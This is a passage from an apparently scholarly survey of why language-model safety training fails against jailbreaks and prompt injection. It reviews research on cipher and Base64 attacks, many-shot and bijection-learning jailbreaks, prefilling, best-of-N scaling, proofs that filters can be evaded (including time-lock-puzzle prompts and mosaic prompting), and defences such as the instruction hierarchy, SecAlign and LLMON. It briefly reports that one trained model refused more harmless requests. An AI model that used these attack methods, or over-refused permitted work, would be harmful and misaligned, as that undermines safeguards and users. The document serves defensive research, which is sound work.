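Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to be easier to attack, but they called the result "potentially unsurprising". A weak agent that accepts an attacker's instruction often bungles the job, just as it bungles its user's. In symbols,

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent accepts the instruction) × P(agent completes the job | it accepts)

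A rise in the second factor alone would produce the trend. Nobody measured that factor directly, but an agent's success on ordinary tasks is a rough substitute for it, so the last column roughly estimates the first factor. Across the ten models, the correlation between ordinary performance and attack success is about 0.73. It falls to about 0.37 when the last column replaces the raw attack success rate, and to about 0.1 if Command R+ is also left out. The correction is crude because attackers' tasks may be easier or harder than users' tasks. Still, most of the trend in this table could come from competence alone.

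An agent's incompetence protects potential victims, because a thief can't steal through an agent that can't make a bank transfer. But buyers don't want such an agent, and the protection disappears as developers make agents more useful.

The table also shows how much vulnerability depends on the developer. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o were almost equally good at ordinary tasks, but the attack succeeded about four times as often against GPT-4o. The attack's wording mattered too, since three other injections each succeeded less than 6% of the time against GPT-4o. The trend reverses if an attacker only wants to stop the agent from doing its job properly, because stronger agents completed more of their users' tasks while under attack.

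### Why safety training fails

The benchmarks show that models follow instructions they shouldn't, but not why safety training fails to prevent it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons that researchers still use to explain jailbreaks: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests that mostly came from the developers' own safety tests, and labelled the responses by hand.

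Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that sets them against each other. For example, a user might add a harmless-looking rule about how the reply should begin. Models learn not to refuse harmless rules, so the model begins as asked. If the opening sounds willing, the rest of the reply is likely to be willing as well, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

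P(refusal | request, willing opening) < P(refusal | request)

In the text that the model learned from, people who begin by agreeing seldom refuse in the next sentence.

This method worked on GPT-4 for 22% of the requests. When the researchers replaced the willing opening with a plain greeting, the figure fell to 6%, which suggests that the content of the opening mattered and not just the presence of a rule. Another method, which forbade the usual wording of refusals, worked for 25% of the requests but never worked when the researchers reversed its rules.

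Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a format in which it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Attacks that used Base64 for both the request and the reply succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 gave an unclear response 91% of the time, usually because it couldn't understand the request, so its lower rate was not a sign of greater caution.

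Role-play attacks gave the opposite result. The best-known one succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75% of requests to GPT-4, but never on Claude. If an attacker could try 28 of the methods on each request, all three models complied with all 32 requests. By this measure, the weaker model was as easy to exploit as the stronger ones, although the attacks that worked differed between models.

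### Why they expected scale not to help

Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would not by itself solve either problem. For competing objectives, they pointed to the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. Roughly, its training maximised

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) − γ × (loss on pretraining text)

where the reward reflects human preferences and β and γ set the weight of the other two terms. A bigger network trained on this formula still has to trade good behaviour against staying close to what it learned before.

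This shows that the conflict remains as models grow, but not that safety training must fail. If the reward for refusing harmful requests is large enough, refusing could score best however an attacker words the request. Claude's perfect record against role-play attacks suggests that developers can resolve particular conflicts in favour of safety. But Claude also refused a harmless control question presented in the same role-play, so it may have learned to reject the role-play format rather than harmful requests.

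The argument from mismatched generalisation is stronger. A model can be exploited through any kind of input that it understands but its safety training doesn't cover. More pretraining widens the range of inputs it understands. Safety coverage grows only if developers extend the training or the model applies what it has learned about refusing to new kinds of input, and nothing guarantees that it will do so widely enough. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-shifting code, but suggested that GPT-5 might, which would give developers another kind of input to cover.

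"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't read Base64 can't spot a harmful request written in it. This claim is only about scale, so better safety training could still keep up.

Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures weren't well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation. It proposes that techniques a model resists separately can succeed together because the combination falls outside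 its safety training. Combinations were also the most effective attacks in Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, where the best one succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4. They failed on GPT-3.5 because it couldn't follow such complicated prompts.

### Attacks that a weak model cannot follow

If mismatched generalisation is right, attackers should be able to use almost anything that a model understands but its safety training neglects. Yuan and colleagues (2023) pursued this idea with ciphers in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*. Each cipher works only on models above a certain level of ability.

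Developers can also prepare defenses against ciphers that are already known. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) ran 11 older encoding attacks, including two from Yuan and colleagues, on five newer models. They counted a harmful request as a success if any of the 11 attacks worked. Among the three Claude models tested, the success rate fell as capability rose, from 39.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 27.8% for the larger Claude 3 Opus and 20.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among OpenAI's models, it was higher for the more capable model, at 28.1% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

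Many-shot jailbreaking uses a different skill, which is learning from examples in the prompt. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot jailbreaking*, found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law. If n is the number of examples, the average loss on a harmful answer is roughly

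C × n^(−α) + K

where C, α and K are constants for a given model and task. As n grows, the loss falls and the harmful answer becomes more likely. Larger models tended to learn faster from the examples, which corresponds to a larger α.

The usual kinds of safety training mostly raised C and left α unchanged, so the attack needed more examples but still worked. With α at 0.5, for instance, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples to bring the first term back to where it was. The attack also depends on the model accepting very long prompts, and developers were raising the limit on prompt length at the time because customers wanted to use long documents.

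Huang and colleagues combined codes with learning from examples in a method called bijection learning. The attacker makes up a random code, teaches it to the model during the conversation, and then uses it for the harmful request and the reply. Safety training couldn't have included that particular code, because it didn't exist before the attack. The attacker can make a new one for every attempt.

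The researchers could adjust how hard the code was. Small models understood and refused requests written in an easy code, and wrote gibberish when the code was very hard. The attack worked best between these extremes, and the best code for the stronger Claude models was harder than for the weakest. With 20 attempts at each of 320 harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 82.1% of the requests for Claude 3 Haiku, 78.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 86.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human reviewers removed false positives from the automatic judge's count.

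Huang and colleagues concluded that the attack gets stronger with scale, but their figures are mixed. GPT-4o-mini complied with 64.1% of the requests within 36 attempts, while the stronger GPT-4o complied with 59.1% within 40. The same code worked best on both. In a smaller test with 35 requests, the attack's peak success rate was higher on the more capable model in each family. Cost limited how thoroughly they could tune the attack against the expensive models, so the true rates for those may be higher.

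They doubted that mismatched generalisation fully explains the attack. They proposed instead that the model has to translate the code, work out an answer and check for harm all at once, and that the translation leaves too little computation for the check. In support, they found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell steadily as the code got harder. This shows that the code overloads the model in general, but not that overload disables refusal, because an unfamiliar code could cause the two separately. If overload is the cause, a stronger model facing the same code should have more computation to spare and refuse more often, whereas unfamiliarity alone gives no reason to expect this.

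Huang and colleagues also tested safety-capability parity by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to filter conversations with another copy of itself. Although the filter was as capable as its target, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 73.8% to about 64%. A filter built on the weaker Haiku blocked nearly every attack, but it also flagged 96% of harmless requests. Parity may be necessary, as Wei and colleagues argued, but it was far from sufficient in this test.

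### Obedience and understanding

The studies suggest that capability can make a model easier to exploit in two ways. A more capable model may be more obedient, carrying out any instruction in its input, including an attacker's. It may also understand more kinds of input, which lets attackers write requests in formats that its safety training doesn't cover. The prize task and the *DecodingTrust* tests mainly involve obedience, while Base64 and the invented codes mainly involve understanding. Many-shot jailbreaking is harder to classify because the attacker only gives the model examples to imitate, without telling it to misbehave or disguising anything.

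The way a weaker model fails often shows whether a stronger model is more vulnerable because it understands more or because it is more obedient. GPT-3.5 responded to Base64 with confusion, so the stronger model's extra vulnerability came from understanding. If a weak model understands a plain instruction but continues its original task, while a stronger one drops the task and obeys, the difference is in obedience. A success rate alone hides this distinction because it counts an attack as failed whether the model misunderstood, refused or ignored it.

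A model's tendency to follow instructions can help defenders as well as attackers. In BIPIA, Yi and colleagues tried moving the outside material to an earlier turn and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. The share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4 fell from 31.0% to 20.6% overall, and from 28.6% to 1.0% on code. GPT-4 still did worse overall than the smaller Vicuna models with the same defence, but it could clearly act on a warning. Such a model needs to learn whose instructions to follow, because making it worse at following instructions in general would weaken the warning as well as the attack.

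Defenders find it harder than attackers to exploit a model's wider understanding. A model that can read a coded request could in principle recognise that the request is harmful, and developers can train it to do so in the formats they think of, but an attacker needs only one format they missed. This supports the claim that the range of possible attacks grows with capability, although the average success rate can still fall, as it did for the older encodings across the three Claude models.

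The early evidence is also limited. *DecodingTrust* mainly tested two models, *Jailbroken* three and bijection learning mainly five. The larger benchmarks used fixed attacks, and an injection that happens to suit GPT-4o may be a poor guide to the worst that a determined attacker could do to Claude 3 Opus. Safety training also differed greatly between developers, and outsiders did not know by how much. At the time, Huang and colleagues acknowledged research arguing that greater scale can improve results on safety benchmarks. Later comparisons across many more models do not show the same trend.

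## 2023 to 2026: proofs and models of why some attack always exists

The argument that the flaw lies in the design depends on a generalisation from experience, that a model that has learned a rule will still break it on some inputs. Since 2023, several groups have tried to replace this generalisation with a proof. They have proved a good deal about idealised models and filters, but how far the results apply to real systems depends on how closely those systems meet the assumptions.

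### A prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The idea comes from pretraining. Some of the training text is polite and some is abusive, and a model that predicts all of it has to be able to continue either kind. The probability of any text s is then

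P(s) = α × P₋(s) + (1 − α) × P₊(s)

where P₋ is the bad generator, P₊ the good one, and α the weight of the bad one before anybody has typed anything. Safety training makes α small.

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. After the text s, the odds of the bad generator against the good one are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Text that the bad generator would be more likely to produce therefore counts as evidence for it, and the model's continuation shifts towards it.

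Suppose α is one in a million and each token of the attacker's prompt supplies 0.1 nats of evidence, multiplying the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105. The two generators reach even odds after ln(1,000,000) / 0.1 ≈ 138 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. If the developer trains α down to one in a trillion, the bad behaviour becomes a million times rarer, but the attacker needs only twice as many tokens, about 276, because each extra token multiplies the odds.

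Wolf and colleagues count evidence by the sentence. They write β for the least evidence that a sentence from the bad generator supplies on average, and they score behaviour from −1 (worst) to +1 (best). Their main theorem is that some prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the model's expected score to within ε of the bad generator's level. Common precautions lengthen the attack without preventing it. A protective system prompt adds length in proportion to its own, and choosing the best of n replies adds only ln(n)/β sentences. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good generator, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

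Nobody can extract the two generators from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory by training a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and using it in place of the bad generator. When they fed its sentences to the original model, that model turned disagreeable after about three, close to what the fitted values of α and β predicted. Across their experiments, ln(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30, which corresponds to a starting weight for the bad generator of between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Each sentence supplied 5 to 20 nats.

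They also found that β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the pretrained one, and conjectured from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. The experiments covered attitudes such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model may pick these up from its context more readily than a willingness to explain how to make a weapon.

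### What the bound assumes

Any probability distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so the mixture is a very weak assumption on its own. The theorem's stronger assumptions are that each sentence keeps providing evidence however long the prompt becomes, and that the bad generator keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt.

In the many-shot experiments of 2024, each further example moved the model less than the one before, which cast doubt on the condition about evidence. Wolf and colleagues show that an attack still exists if the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly enough, but the formula for its required length changes. They add that capping prompt length could serve as a guardrail.

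The condition that the bad generator stays bad is more open to dispute. A developer could train a model on long hostile prompts followed by refusals, until no part of the mixture keeps misbehaving throughout such a prompt. The attacker's prompt could then no longer shift weight to a part that does. The model could still give harmful replies occasionally, because sampling gives nearly every reply some tiny probability, but rare harmful replies scattered over many prompts don't amount to a generator that stays bad whatever it reads. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it is unsafe against adversarial prompts, but their proof supports this only if the remaining behaviour is as persistent as they assume.

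The guarantee that some attack exists depends only slightly on the token stream. Role tags could make a user's words weaker evidence about how the assistant will behave, which would lower β. The attacker would then need a longer prompt, but the guarantee would fail only if the tags made the user's words no evidence at all.

### Filters around the model

The mixture bound covers a model on its own. Companies also use separate programs to screen prompts before they reach the model and replies before they reach the user, and these programs might catch attacks that still work after training.

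Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Since language models write programs, no filter can correctly sort every program they write into harmful and harmless.

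Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter that blocks whatever it can't verify would let no harmful program through, but it would also block many useful ones.

Glukhov and colleagues' other proof concerns codes and doesn't assume unlimited memory. Suppose a model can apply any reversible code that a user describes, and the user can decode the result. A filter that receives only the reply "Lunch starts at one" can't tell whether it is about lunch or is a forbidden text in code. If a forbidden text is still forbidden once encoded, as they assume, the filter has to allow every possible output or none.

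This proof is weaker than it looks because it allows any code. If a user's private codebook turns "Lunch starts at one" into three pages of instructions, the user already had those instructions in the codebook. A code that saves the user any work has to be a fairly short rule, chosen before the reply exists. Simple rules like this tend to produce gibberish, which a cautious filter can block. A filter that also receives the user's messages may find the rule there. If the user has encoded the rule too, the filter may have to do as much work as the model to find out what the user asked for.

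In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) built a proof on that difference in work using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers. In the standard puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two large primes. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but a solver who doesn't know them has to do t squarings in a row, starting from r.

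In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but a much faster filter does not. The locked request looks like random digits. The attacker feeds these digits to software that writes innocent prompts and normally uses random digits to choose its words, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. The filter can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

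The results on filters differ mainly in what they assume:

| Result | What no filter can do | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, programs | Judge every program correctly | Computers with unlimited memory |
| Glukhov and colleagues, codes | Separate permitted outputs from forbidden ones | The model can apply any reversible code, and the user may know how to undo it |
| Ball and colleagues, prompts | Recognise a hidden request while passing innocent prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter is much faster than the model |
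| Ball and colleagues, prompts with keys | The same, even with any polynomial running time | The model cooperates with the attacker, and one-way functions (for a shared secret key) or public-key encryption exist |
| Ball and colleagues, outputs | Recognise harmful outputs, even with more computing time than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the harm does not show in the text |

Ball and colleagues prove that a model exists which no fast filter can protect. Most cryptographers would accept the proof's assumptions about puzzles and encryption. The model is more doubtful, and Ball and colleagues concede that it behaves in a contrived way. It decodes hidden requests without being told to, so the prompts can look innocent. To get an ordinary model to do the same, a user would have to explain the procedure, and a filter could read the explanation.

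They reply that contrived flaws tend to become real ones, and cite a weakness in Ethereum contracts that once seemed purely theoretical and that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that any current model resembles theirs. Their result on outputs is even narrower, because they note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in a text, and a recipe for a bomb is usually recognisable as one.

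Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model. Their proof does not rule out a model that solves the puzzle, reads the request and refuses it. Wolf and colleagues' theorem limits what training can achieve, but it does not apply to filters. Neither result covers a well-trained model with a good filter around it, which is how companies usually deploy their strongest models.

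Glukhov and colleagues describe another attack, called mosaic prompting. A user who knows how a malicious program fits together asks for its parts in separate conversations. Each part has ordinary uses, so the model is right to supply it, and the user then assembles the program alone. No filter that examines one conversation at a time can prevent this. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend computer security methods, such as controlling who has access and monitoring what users do over time.

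### Safety training that stops after a few words

The proofs show that attacks exist under certain conditions, but they don't explain why so many simple ones have worked. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a reason in how safety training changes a model. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. The two versions of each model gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but similar probabilities to the tokens after that.

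Even without safety training, a model can refuse most harmful requests if its response starts with a refusal. When the researchers made the Llama base model, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed by making refusals more likely at the start and changing little else, and the results suggest that it did so.

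The shortcut fails if the reply starts differently. As the researchers started the reply with more tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some companies let customers write the start of a reply. Other jailbreaks, including those that set a model's objectives against each other, are designed to produce the same effect through the prompt.

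Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write example answers rarely start to explain something harmful and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for what it would have written after one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to how autoregressive models generate text. They define autoregressive consistency as a model's growing certainty about the next token as a reply proceeds. In the ideal case, for any ε > 0, there is a position after which the base model gives every next token of the reply a probability above 1 − ε.

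This matters because models learn little from what they already predict. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gave it. A token at 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, and one at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. If the base model can finish a refusal by itself, the opening gets nearly all the training. Lyu and colleagues prove that past the critical position, the gradient of the next-token probabilities (how strongly they respond to a change in the network's parameters) is less than

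C × √(2ε)

where C limits how sharply the network's raw scores respond. They extend this to a fixed number of training steps, provided that the steps are small enough, and show that the later probabilities then stay close to the base model's.

The explanation is plausible, but the theorem fits real models only loosely. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose quickly after the opening and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues say that values around 0.5 are high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do. But if ε is 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1, and the bound excludes nothing. The theorem also assumes a limit on the total amount of training, so it can't show that longer training would fail to reach the later tokens. Lyu and colleagues present the measurements as support for a weaker version of their assumption. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for their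 account comes more from experiments than from the proof.

Their experiments show that harmful words forced into the middle of a refusal could also make the model switch to a harmful answer, even after many tokens of refusal. With 50 forced tokens, a Llama 2 model that had received further training on ordinary refusals gave harmful answers 80.4% of the time, wherever the words appeared. Training it to recover from a harmful start, as Qi and colleagues had proposed, cut the rate to 9.0% for words at the start but only to 22.3% for words in the middle. Training it to recover from harmful words at the worst of 32 random positions brought the rate to 11.0% for words at the start and 3.4% for words in the middle.

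The same training also helped against jailbreaks that use only the prompt. The success rate of one automated search for disruptive strings of text fell from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 requests. Nobody designed a new attack against the retrained model, so these figures probably overstate its robustness. Even so, the retraining removed most of the weakness although the model was still autoregressive.

Other work suggests that depth is largely a matter of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, the new order suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models partway through a harmful reply. When the researchers inserted the role tag that opens the assistant's turn, the network's internal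 state at that tag clearly showed that the reply was harmful, and the signal grew clearer as the reply grew longer. So the models kept writing even though they had the information they needed to stop.

Autoregression probably makes shallow training more likely, since a model that writes in order can rely on the opening of its response. Only tests on models that write in some other way can settle how much it contributes.

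### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who can't find a clever prompt can still try a crude one many times. In best-of-N jailbreaking, software makes random changes to a forbidden request and resends it until the model answers. Real requests differ in their chance of success per attempt. If they all had the same chance, the share still unanswered after N attempts would fall exponentially.

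If three requests have a 10%, 1% and 0.1% chance of being answered on each attempt, the expected share still unanswered is about 75% after 10 attempts each, 42% after 100 and 12% after 1,000. The decline is slow because the easy requests tend to be answered first, leaving the hard ones. After 10,000 attempts the share is 0.0015%. By then only the hardest request matters, so the share falls exponentially.

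Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, described the slow decline with a formula. They assumed that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For large N, the attack success rate is then approximately

1 − C × N^(−a)

where C depends on a and b. The parameter a is small when many requests are very hard. If a is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the share of requests that still fail. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that rankings can change. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than a rival on a single attempt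 and overtook it by the fifteenth.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that a strong attack changes the shape of the curve. They sampled models repeatedly, with and without text that an automated search had found to weaken refusals. They call this text a prompt injection, although the attacker is the user. Without it, the success rate after k samples followed the same kind of power law, 1 − C × k^(−ν). With it, the rate for weaker models followed

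1 − C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

ν depends on how many requests are close to the safest one, and μ depends on how safe that request is. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive and the exponential dominates. Halder and colleagues interpret the change from power law to exponential as the attack making harmful replies more likely for every request, including the safest.

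Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a simpler explanation. Any test uses a finite number of requests, and the average over P of them is a sum of P exponentials. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to break even the hardest request, that request dominates the share still failing, which is then roughly

(1 − p_min)^N / P

where p_min is the hardest request's chance per attempt. The three requests above behave in just this way. On this account, the exponential reflects the size of the test set and would appear later if the researchers had used more requests.

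Biroli sent up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests to small open models. When he recalculated the curve from random subsets of the requests, the crossover came sooner for small subsets and later for large ones, as his explanation predicts. He also disputes the power law. In his model, the logarithm of the chance of success follows a bell curve across requests, and the exponent is not constant but approaches

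(ln N − m) / σ²

at very large N, where m is the average of −ln p across requests and σ its spread. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. When he used up to 100 attempts to predict the results at 10,000, his errors were less than half those of Feng and colleagues' formula for both models he compared.

Biroli's evidence is strong for his own data but less decisive for Halder and colleagues' data, because he used random alterations, mostly noise added inside the network, and says his model doesn't cover attacks that search step by step for a better prompt. A strong attack could also raise p_min enough to bring the finite-size effect into the range that Halder and colleagues measured, so their curves alone can't distinguish the two explanations. If they repeated their tests with larger sets of requests and the crossover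 stayed where it was, it would be a property of the attack and the model.

If the exponential is real, a defender should expect an attacker who keeps trying to succeed soon on almost every request. Otherwise, the attacker can keep failing on a few very hard requests for a long time.

### Existence and cost

If every possible reply has a probability above zero, an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed. This is true of any system that chooses its words at random, whether or not the number of attempts needed is practical. At one chance in a billion per attempt, a 50% chance of success takes about 693 million attempts. Under the stricter of Biroli's criteria, as many as 43 of his 400 requests failed on all 10,000 attempts, and the models he tested were far weaker than the best of 2026.

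The effort of finding a prompt also separates the mixture bound from a practical attack. A prompt of 138 tokens is short, but the attacker has to know which tokens to use. Wolf and colleagues drew theirs from a disagreeable copy of the model, which they could make because Llama's weights are public. An outsider attacking a closed model has to find a substitute for that copy or search by trial and error.

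Attackers and defenders can both use more computing power. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compared four kinds of attack and found that success rises with the attacker's computing power and then levels off. Methods that reword the prompt needed less computing power than those that optimise it mathematically. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that many-shot attacks of a fixed size tended to fail completely as the model used more computation to answer. So even if some attack exists for every model, attacks can still become harder to carry out each year.

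Most of these results are also not specific to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The mixture bound applies to any text predictor that meets its conditions. The limits on filters apply to any program able to follow complicated instructions, and the arithmetic of repeated attempts applies to anything with a fixed chance of failure. Only autoregressive consistency depends on how the model generates text, and other networks that generate one token at a time would share it. Replacing the transformer would avoid these limits only if the replacement were less general or never made errors.

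The theory gives mixed support to the claim that capability makes models easier to exploit. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about codes requires a model that can apply any code correctly, and better models come closer to that. Ball and colleagues' proof requires a model that can do much more computation than its filter, so it becomes more relevant if companies enlarge their models but still limit their filters to little computation. Measurements of repeated attempts suggest the opposite. In Halder and colleagues' tests, a strong OpenAI model's resistance to attack fell slowly, following the power law, while a small Llama model's fell exponentially. Biroli found the larger of two safety-trained Qwen models harder to break than the smaller. He also tested the larger model's base version and found almost no resistance, with about half of the attempts succeeding on a typical altered request. The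 base and safety-trained versions have the same architecture, so the difference came from training.

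## 2024 to 2026: attempts to separate instructions from data

Safety training can make a model much harder to jailbreak without changing its architecture. If prompt injection is an ordinary bug, engineers should be able to fix it too, by giving models a working boundary between the instructions they should follow and the data they should only read. Since 2024, researchers have tried to build that boundary into the model's training, the numbers that represent each token, and the software around the model, but so far only the software methods have produced guarantees.

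### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over those from tools (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024). They wanted the model to ignore a lower-level instruction only if it conflicted with a higher-level one or was unrelated to the task. If the model ignored all lower-level instructions, a customer couldn't get a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish.

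They generated training examples of both kinds. For harmless instructions, a language model wrote a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. The researchers put the parts at different levels and trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. If s is the higher-level text, d the lower-level text, and d* the same text with an attacker's instruction added, the aim is

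P(y | s, d*) ≈ P(y | s, d)

for every reply y. Training pushes the model towards this on the examples in the training set. Whether it also holds for other instructions is something the researchers can only test.

Training on the hierarchy examples helped to some extent. It raised robustness by up to 63% compared with a model that had the same training without them. Robustness also rose against injections through tools other than a web browser, even though the researchers had deliberately left those injections out of the training.

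Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned the hierarchy. But according to their appendix, they put the jailbreaks in the system message, the level the model should trust most. If so, the hierarchy can't explain the refusals, and the model may simply have learned to refuse text that looks like an attack. That would also explain why it refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

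For simplicity, the researchers treated every instruction in a web page as hostile. An assistant trained this way might refuse to fill in the caterer's form the way he asks, even if the employee told it to. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later refined the ranking by using five levels and treating violations near the top as more severe. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their own models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

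### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Many applications need only two levels, instructions and data. A program that summarises emails, for example, never has to obey an email. For such programs, *StruQ* (2024) proposed something close to the parameterised prompts that Willison had hoped for in 2022. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately. Software deletes any reserved markers from the data, then joins the two parts using those markers. The model is trained to follow only the instruction part. In tests, this stopped a wide range of attacks written by people but only reduced the success rate of attacks found by mathematical optimisation.

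*SecAlign* (2024) kept the markers and changed the training. Its software takes an ordinary exercise, such as writing a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and adds an unrelated question to the data, such as whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer, y⁺, is the function, and the bad answer, y⁻, is about dinosaurs. Nobody has to label the answers, because the software knows which question it planted. Training then increases

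log [P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)]

where x is the whole input and P₀ gives the probabilities before this training. Training on good answers alone would target only the first term, whereas SecAlign also directly penalises the bad answer. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which introduced attacks aimed at this kind of defence, reports that SecAlign had earlier held both handwritten attacks and a strong automated search to a success rate of about zero.

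In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues at IBM (2026) gave every passage in the prompt its own identifier. A separate block names the instruction to carry out and the passages to use as data. The model learns to follow an instruction only if a block names it, however commanding it sounds. They trained two of IBM's Granite models on 4.4 million examples, including 130,000 with planted instructions, and compared them with versions that had ordinary chat training. The table gives the share of attack prompts that succeeded. In the last row, the attacker had up to 20 turns of conversation.

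| Attack | 3B, ordinary | 3B, LLMON | 8B, ordinary | 8B, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in text, published benchmark | 100% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Planted in tool output, published benchmark | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Planted in data, IBM's security team | 97.2% | 15.4% | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| Typed by the user, IBM's security team | 82.4% | 62.9% | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| Built up over a conversation, IBM's security team | 85.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% | 63.0% |

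When IBM's security team generated thousands of variations on known attacks, 15% to 20% of those that used planted instructions succeeded, although such attacks had nearly stopped working on the published benchmarks. The variations followed fixed strategies, so an attacker who studied the model could probably do better. Shbita and colleagues accurately describe the result of the training as "a learned behavior rather than an enforced guarantee". The training had little effect on general ability, as the smaller model's average score didn't change and the larger one's fell by 1.4 points.

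### Marking every token

Markers show where a passage begins and ends, but the words inside it enter the network in the same form as any others. The network first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "forward" gets the same embedding in an employee's request as in a stranger's email. The network has to use the surrounding text to distinguish the two.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) changes the numbers themselves. It sorts text into four levels of authority and gives each level a learned list of numbers, which the software adds to every token:

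input = embedding of the token + embedding of its level

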